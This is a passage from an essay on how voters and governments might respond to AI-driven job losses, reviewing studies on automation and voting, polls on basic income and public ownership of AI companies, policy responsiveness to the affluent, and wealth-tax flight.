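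Computers seem to have had a similar effect on opinion. Yeon (2022), in *Technological Change and Demand for Redistribution*, found that support for redistribution fell most in the American occupations that adopted computers most between 1978 and 2018, even after allowing for pay. Yeon explains this with a model in which computers increase the reward for learning new skills and a more progressive tax takes away part of it. When Yeon ran the model with the same technology but without letting workers acquire skills, voters chose more progressive taxes. Full automation would make new skills worthless in the labour market, so on this account the main reason for exposed workers' opposition would disappear.

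AI may already have affected an American election, through hiring rather than job losses. Antoniades and colleagues compared how counties voted in 2020 and 2024, using job advertisements to measure where demand for AI workers had grown. Where demand was one standard deviation higher, the Democrats' vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher. The difference was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. They attribute this partly to moderate voters rewarding the government for a good local economy and partly to educated workers, who lean left, moving in.

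The Democrats held the presidency at the time, so a reward for the party in power would look the same as a move to the left. If moderates were rewarding the incumbent party, an AI boom under a Republican president should help Republicans. The effect is also surprisingly large, since one standard deviation is a rise of only about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI. Places that attract such jobs may have changed in other ways that the study could not measure.

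None of this shows how people vote after losing a job to AI. About 21% of American employees in a Gallup survey said their employer had laid people off in the first quarter of 2026, but employees did not see AI as the main cause (Fox Business, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, 2026). Researchers cannot easily study political reactions to AI layoffs until people attribute layoffs to AI.

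Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs found in experiments that people who see AI as replacing human work become less satisfied with democracy and take less part in political debates about technology, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. If this carries over to elections, some of the people with most to gain from redistribution will not vote. Granulo suggests that telling people they can still shape AI's effects through democratic choices might change this.

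### If professionals lose their jobs

Lall's result depends on what workers expect, so it could reverse quickly. An accountant who thinks AI will raise accountants' pay has a reason to oppose higher taxes. If AI instead makes most accountants redundant, the same concern for income becomes a reason to support higher taxes. The Republicans in Margalit's study changed their views this way when they lost their jobs, and an accountant whose whole profession had disappeared would be less likely to change back.

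AI might also lead professionals to put more effort into politics. Balcázar (2025), in *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation*, models workers and a firm that each divide their resources between production and politics, which includes voting, donations and union activity. In the simplest version, each side's share of output equals its share of total political effort. If workers put in 30 units and the firm 60, workers receive a third. When AI lowers the value of skilled work, skilled workers give up less by spending time on politics, so they spend more time on it. If workers raised their effort to 60 and the firm stayed at 60, they would receive half.

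The firm would respond, however, and in the model it starts with more resources. Balcázar concludes that the conflict intensifies even as workers become weaker. Full automation would take both changes further, because people would have all their time for politics but no wages to donate. They could still vote and protest, but campaigns also cost money, and owners would have nearly all of it.

Professionals might put the extra effort into protecting their own work rather than into redistribution. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Licensing rules already stop unlicensed people from working as doctors or lawyers, and both professions could ask governments to apply similar rules to machines. Such protection would probably appeal to them more than a basic income well below their old salary. But it would do nothing for people in unprotected jobs, and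 it would fail once employers or clients could get the work done elsewhere.

AI could still make a left-wing response more likely than robots did, because it threatens different workers. Bloom and Makridis (2026) report that American Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI than those of Republicans. Many graduates already vote for the left, so a left-wing party would be defending its own supporters. Robots and imports, by contrast, hit factory workers while the Democrats were relying more on graduates. Politicians may also find it harder to blame immigrants when an employer replaces its legal department with software, though they could still blame foreign AI companies.

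Parties may nevertheless be slow to take up the issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If so, a party has little to gain by campaigning on it before large losses occur. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a study which found that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow party lines. If a party has told its supporters that AI is good for the economy, some of those who lose their jobs may blame something other than AI.

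Italo Colantone, who also worked on the European robot study, sees one reason for optimism, which is that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so their profits could pay for redistribution. Import competition, by contrast, ruined whole industrial districts and left little to tax. A party could therefore offer displaced workers much more after automation than it could after the factory closures of the 2000s.

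Building a majority for that offer could still be difficult if AI replaces office workers well before it replaces plumbers, carers and drivers. Fewer than half of American adults have a degree, so displaced professionals would need allies among manual workers. Many of those workers moved to the right when robots and imports eliminated factory jobs, and they may not want to help graduates who took little notice at the time.

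## What people say they want: surveys and survey experiments

Surveys can directly measure support for policies that almost no large party has offered. Recent surveys, most of them American, find that most respondents support making AI companies share their wealth, but also that people would rather have work than a payment.

### Jobs before payments

*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports the largest survey. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, and Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that advises Democrats, tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so 40 points means that 70% supported the policy and 30% opposed it.

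After people read the opposing arguments, 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. Twelve had net support of more than 40 points, and 48 had net support of at least 15 points, a majority of about 57% to 43%. People were especially in favor of taking money from corporations and the richest Americans to support workers and families, and of holding AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause.

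CSAIP sorted the policies into four areas. Retraining and other labour-market policies had significantly more support than policies in the other three areas, which were taxes, income support and ownership. These three areas include higher taxes on capital, a basic income and a public wealth fund. CSAIP notes that tax and ownership policies were also the least familiar to people, which may have reduced support for them.

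Linking a policy to AI does not seem to make it more popular. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. So did 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI, if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout. The comparison is a little unfair because CSAIP included general economic policies as benchmarks, and people may already have known and liked many of them.

Three other surveys allow a closer comparison between payments and help with finding work. In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund various programmes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 6,594 people to choose which approach the government should prioritise to protect Americans from job losses. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* let adults tick as many of seven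 policy ideas as they liked.

| Survey | What people did | Support for payments | Support for jobs or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Judged each programme separately | 59% (basic income) | 74% (training), 74% (job creation) |
| Blue Rose Research | Chose one priority | 17% (direct income support) | 54% (creating good jobs) |
| Verasight | Ticked any of seven ideas | 39.9% (dividend for all Americans) | 37.3% (free retraining) |

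In the second row, 17% chose payments, but the other 83% did not necessarily oppose them, because someone who liked both jobs and payments could choose only one. Just 15% wanted the government to do nothing. When people judged a basic income separately, and knew that AI companies would pay for it, most supported it.

The third row is the most surprising, because a dividend for everyone is a basic income under another name, yet it did as well as retraining. Verasight described it as funded by a tax on AI companies and data centres. So a basic income is unpopular mainly by comparison, and how unpopular depends on its name and who pays for it.

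Politicians may be harder to persuade than voters. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). About 76% supported retraining, but a basic income was the only AI policy a majority rejected.

### Half the stock of AI companies

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. This would be a socialist policy if those companies came to own much of the economy's capital. From 18 to 29 June, Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), asking whether they supported a law that would make AI companies hand half of their shares to a public fund. A random half of the sample read that the idea came from Sanders.

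Without his name, 69% supported the transfer, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. With his name, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

The overall drop of 5 points could be due to chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample, which implies about 4 points for each half and 5.6 for the difference between them. If about a third of respondents were Republicans, the margin on their 11-point drop is about 10 points, so Sanders's name probably did put some of them off. A real campaign would repeatedly link the policy to him or another Democrat.

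As Verasight describes it, the question also included no opposing argument, such as that the transfer might drive companies abroad or cut the value of people's pensions. The 69% is therefore not comparable with CSAIP's figures.

### Who pays and who deserves it

A stock transfer can poll well while a basic income polls badly because people think about who pays for the transfer but about who receives the basic income. Sanders's proposal names AI companies, which many Americans distrust. In the same Verasight survey, only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulating AI were genuine attempts to protect the public, and 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Questions about a basic income often don't say who would pay, and people may assume that they would have to pay for it themselves.

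Blue Rose asked how the government should pay for a programme to protect workers from AI. Among respondents, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% chose a tax on people worth more than $50 million. Trump voters and Harris voters were almost equally likely to choose the tax on AI companies (50% and 47%), but Trump voters were less likely than Harris voters to choose the wealth tax (20% and 33%).

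This could become a problem later if much of the gain from automation goes to the firms that use AI, from supermarkets to shipping lines, and to their shareholders. Voters who want AI companies to pay for the jobs they eliminate might not want owners in general to pay.

Ideas about who deserves what also favour the stock transfer. A basic income goes to everyone regardless of what they have contributed, so it can look like charity. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity. On this argument, the public is collecting a return on something it supplied. The argument resembles the wartime demands for compensation that Scheve and Stasavage describe, though the blame falls more on companies than on the state.

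The stock transfer also seems to cost ordinary people nothing. More than half of Americans own some shares, but they may not think of themselves as owners. When Blue Rose gave people a list of statements about their finances in December 2025, only 28% ticked that they owned stocks or bonds, and 38% that they had a retirement or investment account. Opponents of the transfer would have good reason to remind people who overlook their shareholdings that their pension funds own stock.

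### Imagining a world without paid work

The surveys so far asked people about the present or the near future. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose survey that came closer to full automation by asking 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work.

When asked who should own the robots and AI systems, people most often said every citizen should own an equal share. Even more people thought AI companies should share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democrats to favour private ownership, but broad sharing was still the more popular choice among them. Age made little difference. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, concludes that Americans have "a bit of a socialist streak" about AI.

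This is the most direct survey evidence that voters would turn to socialist policies after automation. The evidence is limited because the most common answer may not have been a majority, and the questions described general principles rather than a law that would have costs and leave some people worse off.

Even in this imagined world, people preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. Most thought jobs provide dignity and purpose. Younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them did. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs.

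People outside the United States seem to feel similarly. In the international survey behind CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, respondents also preferred work to a basic income, and 60% expected AI to reduce the number of good jobs over the next decade. But they were unusually familiar with AI. Over half used it daily, and six in ten knew someone who had lost a job to automation.

A preference for jobs does not have to mean less redistribution. If the government guarantees a job at $40,000 a year that a machine could do for $2,000, the other $38,000 is a transfer, and under full automation it would have to come from owners of capital. Voters who reject a basic income might accept a programme that takes just as much from owners, as long as recipients do something in return. The job programme would probably cost more to run than a basic income, since someone would have to organise and supervise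 the work.

Voters who want real jobs, not ones created just to keep people busy, might prefer to restrict the machines. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego and colleagues found some evidence of this in Spain. Workers who worried about technology were hardly more likely than others to want compensation, but they did favour slowing the technology down.

The respondents also live in an economy where a job brings respect and unemployment often brings shame. If almost nobody had a job, there would be little reason to judge a person for not having one, and people might come to mind it less. Retired people already live without paid work, and few see their pensions as charity, although most believe they earned them.

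### Telling people about automation

A survey experiment can test whether people want more redistribution when they learn what machines may do to jobs. Researchers give information about automation to some respondents, chosen at random, and compare their answers with everyone else's. Because the selection is random, any reliable difference must come from the information.

Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) to test whether telling American workers about automation's threat to jobs would make them more favourable to welfare and less hostile to trade and immigration. It might do so if workers wrongly blame immigrants or foreign competitors for lost jobs. The information convinced workers that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

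In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon tested whether people shrug off such warnings because the threat seems distant. They told people that AI could transform work by 2026, by 2030 or only by 2060. Support for retraining and a basic income stayed about the same whichever date people read.

These results look discouraging for anyone who hopes that warnings will build a majority in advance. They are much weaker evidence of what people will want once they have lost their jobs. Losing a job changed the views of the Americans in Margalit's study. Reading a paragraph about automation is a far weaker experience, and the people who read it were still being paid.

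How a text explains automation may affect support for redistribution more than the facts it contains. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2021), Karen Jeffrey tested different kinds of rhetoric on people in Britain. The usual account of technology arriving and jobs disappearing did not increase support for redistribution. Support rose when the text presented the outcome as unfair, with some people benefiting at the expense of others. People may not feel that anyone owes them anything for a technological trend because they see no one to blame for it.

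Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues (2024) described the costs and benefits of automation to people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. This information, especially about prices, changed how fair people thought it was for a firm to automate, but it changed their preferences about government policy much less. A party might therefore find it easier to make voters angry about automation than to persuade them to support a particular remedy.

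In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) describe a survey, begun in 2024, of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including Germany, Poland, South Korea and the United States. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work in different scenarios. They wanted the strictest rules when AI eliminated jobs without bringing firms any extra profit, and much looser ones when AI also created new jobs. This suggests that people don't resent automation most when it makes owners richer.

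People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed views across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to effects on jobs as other voters. Profit seems to have made job losses slightly more acceptable, perhaps because people assumed that they or the wider economy would share in the benefit. If so, they could become less tolerant of job losses once they saw that the profits went to a few owners.

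On balance, Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the October 2026 Axios and CivicScience index, based on a survey of more than 7,300 adults. Those who expected AI to speed up growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who did not expect it to create more jobs led by 30.4 points. The overall index, which also covers quality of life, society and support for AI development and data centres, stood at 41.8 out of 100, where a score below 50 means that negative views outweigh positive ones.

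### How firm these opinions are

People can support a policy without caring enough to vote for it. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points since December 2025. The share who wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI also rose, but AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy. In March, Blue Rose Research asked people to compare the importance of different issues for its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). AI ranked 30th out of 40, although it was rising faster than any other issue. Someone who wants to take half of OpenAI's stock but cares more about 29 other issues may well vote for a party that opposes the idea.

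Opinions on AI also change with small differences in wording. In one Blue Rose question, 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. In another, about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. Blue Rose also found that 56% were worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were worried about losing a job for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI apparently made more people worry.

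Pollsters may choose wording that suits their clients. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises the Blue Rose survey as "a Democratic Party messaging document", citing its last slide, which shows which kinds of video increase support for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, so it has its own interests, but the complaint is fair for some of the questions. One asked whether tech companies should be allowed to profit as much as the free market allows, or should not make "unlimited profits" and should be responsible for the jobs AI eliminates. The second option, which 55% chose, combines two demands, and the phrase "unlimited profits" puts most people off. Verasight's question about stock transfers was worded more neutrally and found an even larger majority, so wording alone cannot explain these results.

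Many people have not worked out what they are supporting. A poll for the magazine The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused the widespread problems they fear. Its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, warned that the answer depends on whether people have $15,000 or $50,000 a year in mind. For about 270 million American adults, the smaller payment would cost roughly $4 trillion a year, or about 13% of GDP, and the larger $13.5 trillion, or about 42%. If capital's share of income is 40%, the smaller payment would take about a third of capital income and the larger would take all of it. The same survey answer could therefore mean support for a large welfare state or for full socialism.

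Past campaigns suggest how much support a detailed proposal might lose or keep. In 2016, 23% of Swiss voters backed a basic income, which campaigners had suggested setting at 2,500 francs a month for each adult. In 1976, Sweden's main trade union confederation backed a proposal by the economist Rudolf Meidner that was close to Sanders's plan. Large companies would issue new shares each year, worth a fifth of their profits, to funds that unions would control. Employers campaigned against it for years, and by the early 1980s more Swedes opposed the funds than supported them. The Social Democrats introduced a much weaker version, which the next centre-right government abolished in the early 1990s.

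The main counterexample is Berlin, which held a referendum in 2021 on taking over the flats of private landlords who owned more than 3,000 each, in return for compensation below the market price. The large landlords and several parties opposed it, but 59% voted in favour. Most Berliners rent, so the voters had a direct interest, and the landlords were few and unpopular, as the owners of AI companies might be. But the vote did not bind the city's government, and over the next three years no flats changed hands because of it.

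## Whether policy follows the majority or the rich

Even if most voters want to share out the income from capital, it will happen only if a government enacts the policy and owners can't stop it. Political scientists have compared American policy with what people at different incomes tell pollsters they want, and their best-known result is discouraging for anyone hoping the majority will get its way.

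### When the middle and the affluent disagree

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in policy. For each question they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, where household income was about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

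Average and affluent citizens often want the same things, so Gilens and Page used a regression to estimate the effect of each group's opinion while holding constant the other group's opinion and the position of interest groups. Average citizens' opinions made almost no difference, with a proposal having about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most of them supported it. The chance rose from 18% when one in five affluent citizens supported a proposal to 45% when four in five did.

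Bashir (2015) objects that this method cannot reliably separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so similar. Bashir ran simulations in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over a fifth of them, the method estimated that average citizens had essentially none.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted majorities in the same data instead. Most middle-income people and most affluent people took the same side on almost 90% of the proposals. On the other 185, the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time and the affluent 53%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

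This near-tie is less reassuring for redistribution than it looks, because in 67 of the 87 disputes the middle won, it wanted nothing to change. Taking most of the income from capital would be a very large change. The table shows how often proposals became policy, depending on who supported them. The top row is calculated from figures reported by Bashir and by Branham and colleagues.

| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted within four years |
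|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 978 | About 40% |
| Only the affluent | 107 | 37% |
| Only the middle | 78 | 26% |
| Neither group | 616 | 23% |

Proposals that the affluent support are about 14 percentage points more likely to be adopted, whether or not the middle agrees. Support from the middle adds only about 3 points. This looks much like Gilens and Page's result, but doesn't rely on the regression that Bashir criticises. However, only 78 proposals had support from the middle but not the affluent, so their 26% adoption rate could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

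Enns is more hopeful in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. Even when the middle and the affluent differ in how strongly they support a policy, the outcome is about what one would expect if politicians listened only to the middle. This is because the proposals the middle likes most also tend to be the ones the affluent like most.

That overlap would probably not extend to socialist policies. People at the 90th percentile are comfortable but are not large owners of capital. When Page and two colleagues surveyed 83 very wealthy people around Chicago in 2011, 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public.

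Researchers applied the same approach to nearly 2,000 survey questions from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and found that policy in all four countries also followed the affluent more closely than people on middle incomes. Before 1998, left-leaning governments were an exception on taxes and welfare, responding to people on low and middle incomes too. After 1998, they no longer differed from right-leaning governments in this way. Yet all four countries redistribute much more than the United States does.

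### Judging by taxes and transfers

In *The Democratic State and Redistribution*, Elkjær and Iversen examine who paid and who received, rather than public opinion, in 17 rich democracies from 1980 onwards. On average, the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income rose by more than a third. As in their study of eighteen democracies, the proportion that the rich contributed to cash transfers stayed about the same. Counting public services such as health care and schools, the top 1%'s net contribution rose from 57% to 68% of the income they had left.

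In Europe even the bottom fifth's income, counting taxes, transfers and services, grew almost as fast as the average. The United States is again the exception. Average income there grew by 77% between 1980 and 2016, but the middle fifth's grew by only 56% and the bottom fifth's by 33%. Elkjær and Iversen conjecture that the United States differs because its institutions give extra weight to conservative rural areas and offer many chances to block a law, its business lobbies are unusually strong, and racial divisions reduce support for welfare. If they are right, democracy redistributes least reliably in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

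The two methods give different results partly because one measures changes and the other measures totals. A government that keeps a large welfare state and ignores most new proposals will look unresponsive in a study of survey questions and generous in a study of taxes. Elkjær and Iversen add that the middle class appears far more influential when researchers ask what level of spending people prefer, rather than whether they want more or less. Studies like Gilens and Page's also give every question equal weight, so a decision about an abortion pill counts as much as a major tax reform. People with vague or inconsistent opinions may still know which party looks after their interests.

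Taxes and transfers are an imperfect measure too. If the rich have paid a constant proportion of their income since 1980, they have probably not gained power over taxes in that time, but they may have had too much from the start. What governments collect still seems the better guide for predicting redistribution. It suggests that as the rich get richer, a democracy will keep taxing them at about the same rate. After automation, that would raise a great deal of money but leave most capital income with its owners.

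### Whether the middle depends on its skills

Elkjær and Iversen found no sign that governments tax the rich less once money can move freely between countries, although many economists had expected this. If anything, the rich contributed a larger share of their income where capital markets were more open. Elkjær and Iversen argue that this is because advanced companies depend on networks of highly skilled people who live near one another. Companies cannot easily move these networks abroad, so they stay and pay the taxes.

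Full automation would remove this protection, but the middle class would keep the votes that give it the balance of power in Elkjær and Iversen's theory. If the middle class lost its economic value, a government might therefore become less able to collect the tax well before the majority became less able to vote for it.

People whose work is in low demand have done fairly well in these countries. Between 1980 and 2016, net cash transfers rose from 18% to 27% of the bottom fifth's after-tax income, even as unions weakened. Elkjær and Iversen doubt that the poor achieved this through their own power, and credit it mainly to middle-class demand for public services and insurance.

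### How owners can resist

The evidence that political donations get donors access to politicians is clearer than the evidence that they change how politicians vote. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), an American campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Attendees met senior officials three to four times as often when the group described them as donors and not just as constituents. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded in 2003 that contributions explained little about how members of Congress voted after accounting for their party and their constituents' views.

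Lobbying may be most effective on details that few voters follow. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Researchers at the University of Kansas estimated that the firms that lobbied for this saved about $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying, though some might have got the tax cut anyway. Voters would certainly notice a law that took half the stock of AI companies, but they would be less likely to notice its rules on valuation, exemptions and deadlines, which could decide how much the public received. AI companies already spend heavily on American elections.

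Owning the media also gives the rich influence, though the measured effects are small. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies carried Fox News by 2000 with towns where they did not, and found that the channel added between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points to the Republican share of the presidential vote. That can decide a close election, but it could not defeat a policy that 69% of people support. Owners can also keep an argument out of their publications. In 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told the opinion section of his newspaper, the Washington Post, to support "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publications. If people come to rely on a few AI systems for information, their owners could have more influence over what people believe than any newspaper owner has now.

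Courts can delay a tax for decades. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a 2% tax on high incomes, ruling that the constitution required Congress to divide such a tax among the states by population. Supporters took 18 years to amend the constitution. The same rule might apply to a federal wealth tax today. When the court upheld a tax on foreign profits in 2024, it left open whether Congress may tax gains on assets that owners have not yet sold. The constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. In Germany, the Constitutional Court ruled in 1995 that the wealth tax treated land too favourably compared with shares. Germany has not collected the tax since 1997 because parliament did not agree on a new version, so opponents only had to prevent a majority from forming to repair it.

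Owners can also threaten to invest elsewhere. In May 2018 Seattle's council voted unanimously to tax large employers $275 per worker to pay for housing and services for homeless people. Amazon had paused planning for a new tower before the vote. Business groups began collecting signatures for a referendum against the tax, and the council repealed it within a month. But in 2020 the council passed a larger tax on big companies' payrolls, which survived. The companies had good reasons to stay, including the tens of thousands of skilled staff who lived nearby.

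France tried something closer to socialism. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, his government nationalised most large banks and several major industrial companies and introduced a wealth tax. Investors moved money abroad, the trade deficit grew, and the government devalued the franc three times in 18 months. In 1983 it turned to austerity. It kept the companies it had taken over, but a conservative government began selling them in 1986. The threat of emigration may also sway voters before anyone leaves. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million Swiss francs after several rich business owners had warned that they would emigrate, though voters may have had other reasons as well.

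### How much wealth leaves

Few rich people emigrate when a wealth tax rises. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2024) studied changes to wealth taxes in Denmark and Sweden and estimated that raising the tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. When a business owner left, employment at the company fell by about a third, but so few left that the effect on the whole economy was tiny.

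Wealth taxes affect how much wealth people declare much more than where they live. In Switzerland, each canton sets its own wealth tax. Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, residents' reported wealth was at least 43% higher after six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving in, and about a fifth from higher house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so people had probably been hiding wealth. Swiss banks do not report their customers' holdings to the tax authorities. In Sweden, where banks did report them, David Seim found much smaller responses, which also came mainly from changes in what people declared rather than in how much they saved.

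These taxes were far lower than a socialist policy would impose. If capital returns 5% a year, a 1% wealth tax takes a fifth of the income, and taking 80% would require a 4% tax. Simple extrapolation from the Scandinavian estimate implies that a 4% tax would drive away about 8% of wealthy taxpayers. If the Swiss response also applied to tax increases and at higher rates, only about a quarter of the wealth would stay on the tax rolls, and a 4% tax would raise no more than a 2% tax. Nobody has tested rates this high, but the gap between the two estimates suggests that enforcement matters more than whether rich people like where they live.

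Governments can improve enforcement. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched leaked bank records with Scandinavian tax data and estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about a quarter of the tax they owed. More than 100 countries have since begun to exchange bank account information automatically, and the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two thirds in a decade.

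Norway shows that voters may keep supporting a wealth tax even when some owners leave. After the government raised the top rate to 1.1% in 2022, a business newspaper counted more than 30 very rich people who emigrated that year, many of them to Switzerland. Parliament responded by tightening the tax people owe on unrealised gains when they move abroad. The Labour government kept the wealth tax and won the 2025 election, in which the tax was a central issue.

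Companies can move profits on paper without moving people, so governments have tried to agree on a minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a 15% minimum for multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million. If a company pays less in one country, others may collect the difference. Dozens of countries have adopted the rules, but the United States refused to let other governments apply them to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American headquarters from the two rules that let one country tax profits reported in another. A country can still charge these groups 15% on profits they report there.

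The agreement shows that many countries can set a common floor, but also that a country with enough economic power can get an exemption for its companies, which in this case include most of the leading AI developers. A 15% floor is also far too low to redistribute most capital income.

Governments might find it easier to charge owners before the machines are built than afterwards. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses a proposal for countries to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. An owner could not escape the charge by moving a finished robot abroad. But the cap would work only if countries agreed on it and could detect secret factories.

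### Which forms of sharing are hardest to undo

A policy also has to outlast the majority that passed it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs. A basic income gives the least control, because the owners keep the capital and citizens can only vote for politicians who will continue to tax those owners. A public wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder and receive dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives citizens these rights directly.

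A basic income may therefore be fragile once the state no longer needs people's work. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work. Rich taxpayers also have a reason to support enforcing taxes on one another, since each pays partly because the law makes the others pay. But Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee.

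Owners could escape most of the cost of a basic income without abolishing it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that they would have an incentive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than output. Suppose a basic income starts at 30% of output and grows by 8% a year while output grows by 10%. After 20 years the payment is more than four times as large, so few people may complain, but it has fallen to 21% of output. After 40 years it is 14%.

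British pensioners fell behind in a similar way after 1980, when the government stopped linking the basic state pension to earnings and raised it only in line with prices. The pension kept its purchasing power but fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Governments took three decades to restore the link. A law that fixed a basic income as a share of capital income would prevent this kind of erosion, but owners of capital could lobby against it.

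A stake in capital grows with the economy without any such rule. It is also harder for opponents to end, because they would have to take property from millions of people, whereas they could end a basic income by stopping the payments. Britain's Child Trust Fund is a small example. From 2005 the government put at least £250 into an account for every child born since September 2002. A new government stopped the payments for later children to save money, but those who already had accounts kept them.

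Governments sometimes take such property. Argentina took over private pension accounts in 2008, Hungary took most of them in 2010 and 2011, and Poland took about half of the assets in 2014. All three promised people state pensions in return. Governments can draw on public wealth funds and state companies more easily, because they can sell shares or spend the proceeds without taking anything from a named person. Britain and France sold most of what they had nationalised.

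People can also lose their stakes by selling them. In the early 1990s Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon owned much of Russian industry. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore argues that people should not be able to transfer their stakes or accumulate other people's. Voters might still demand the right to cash in their stakes. During the pandemic, Chile's Congress let people withdraw part of their pension savings three times, and several million people emptied their accounts.

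Personal stakes are probably the hardest of these policies to undo, but they are also hard to introduce. If the state took the shares from existing owners, it would face the same lobbying and legal challenges as a high tax. A gradual transfer would be less disruptive. If companies issued new shares to citizens each year equal to 2% of their existing stock, citizens would own half after about 35 years, or about 14 years at 5%. Opponents would have several elections to stop the transfer, but each year's shares would give more people something to defend.

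Even shareholders depend on courts and police to make a company pay them. Trammell and Ho consider going further and fitting some machines with switches that let their citizen-owners shut them down, much as workers can stop production by striking. This would give citizens a way to enforce their claims if the state stopped doing so. Trammell and Ho warn that the idea could be extremely dangerous if done badly, and offer it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

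## The fight over AI wealth in 2025 and 2026

American politicians and voters considered several plans for sharing AI wealth in 2025 and 2026. Because these plans had costs and well-funded opponents, they were a harder test of support than a poll. But nearly all voters still lived on wages or pensions, and few had lost a job to AI.

### The bill to take half the shares

Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor who owned 10% would be left with 5%. Companies with other businesses,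 such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

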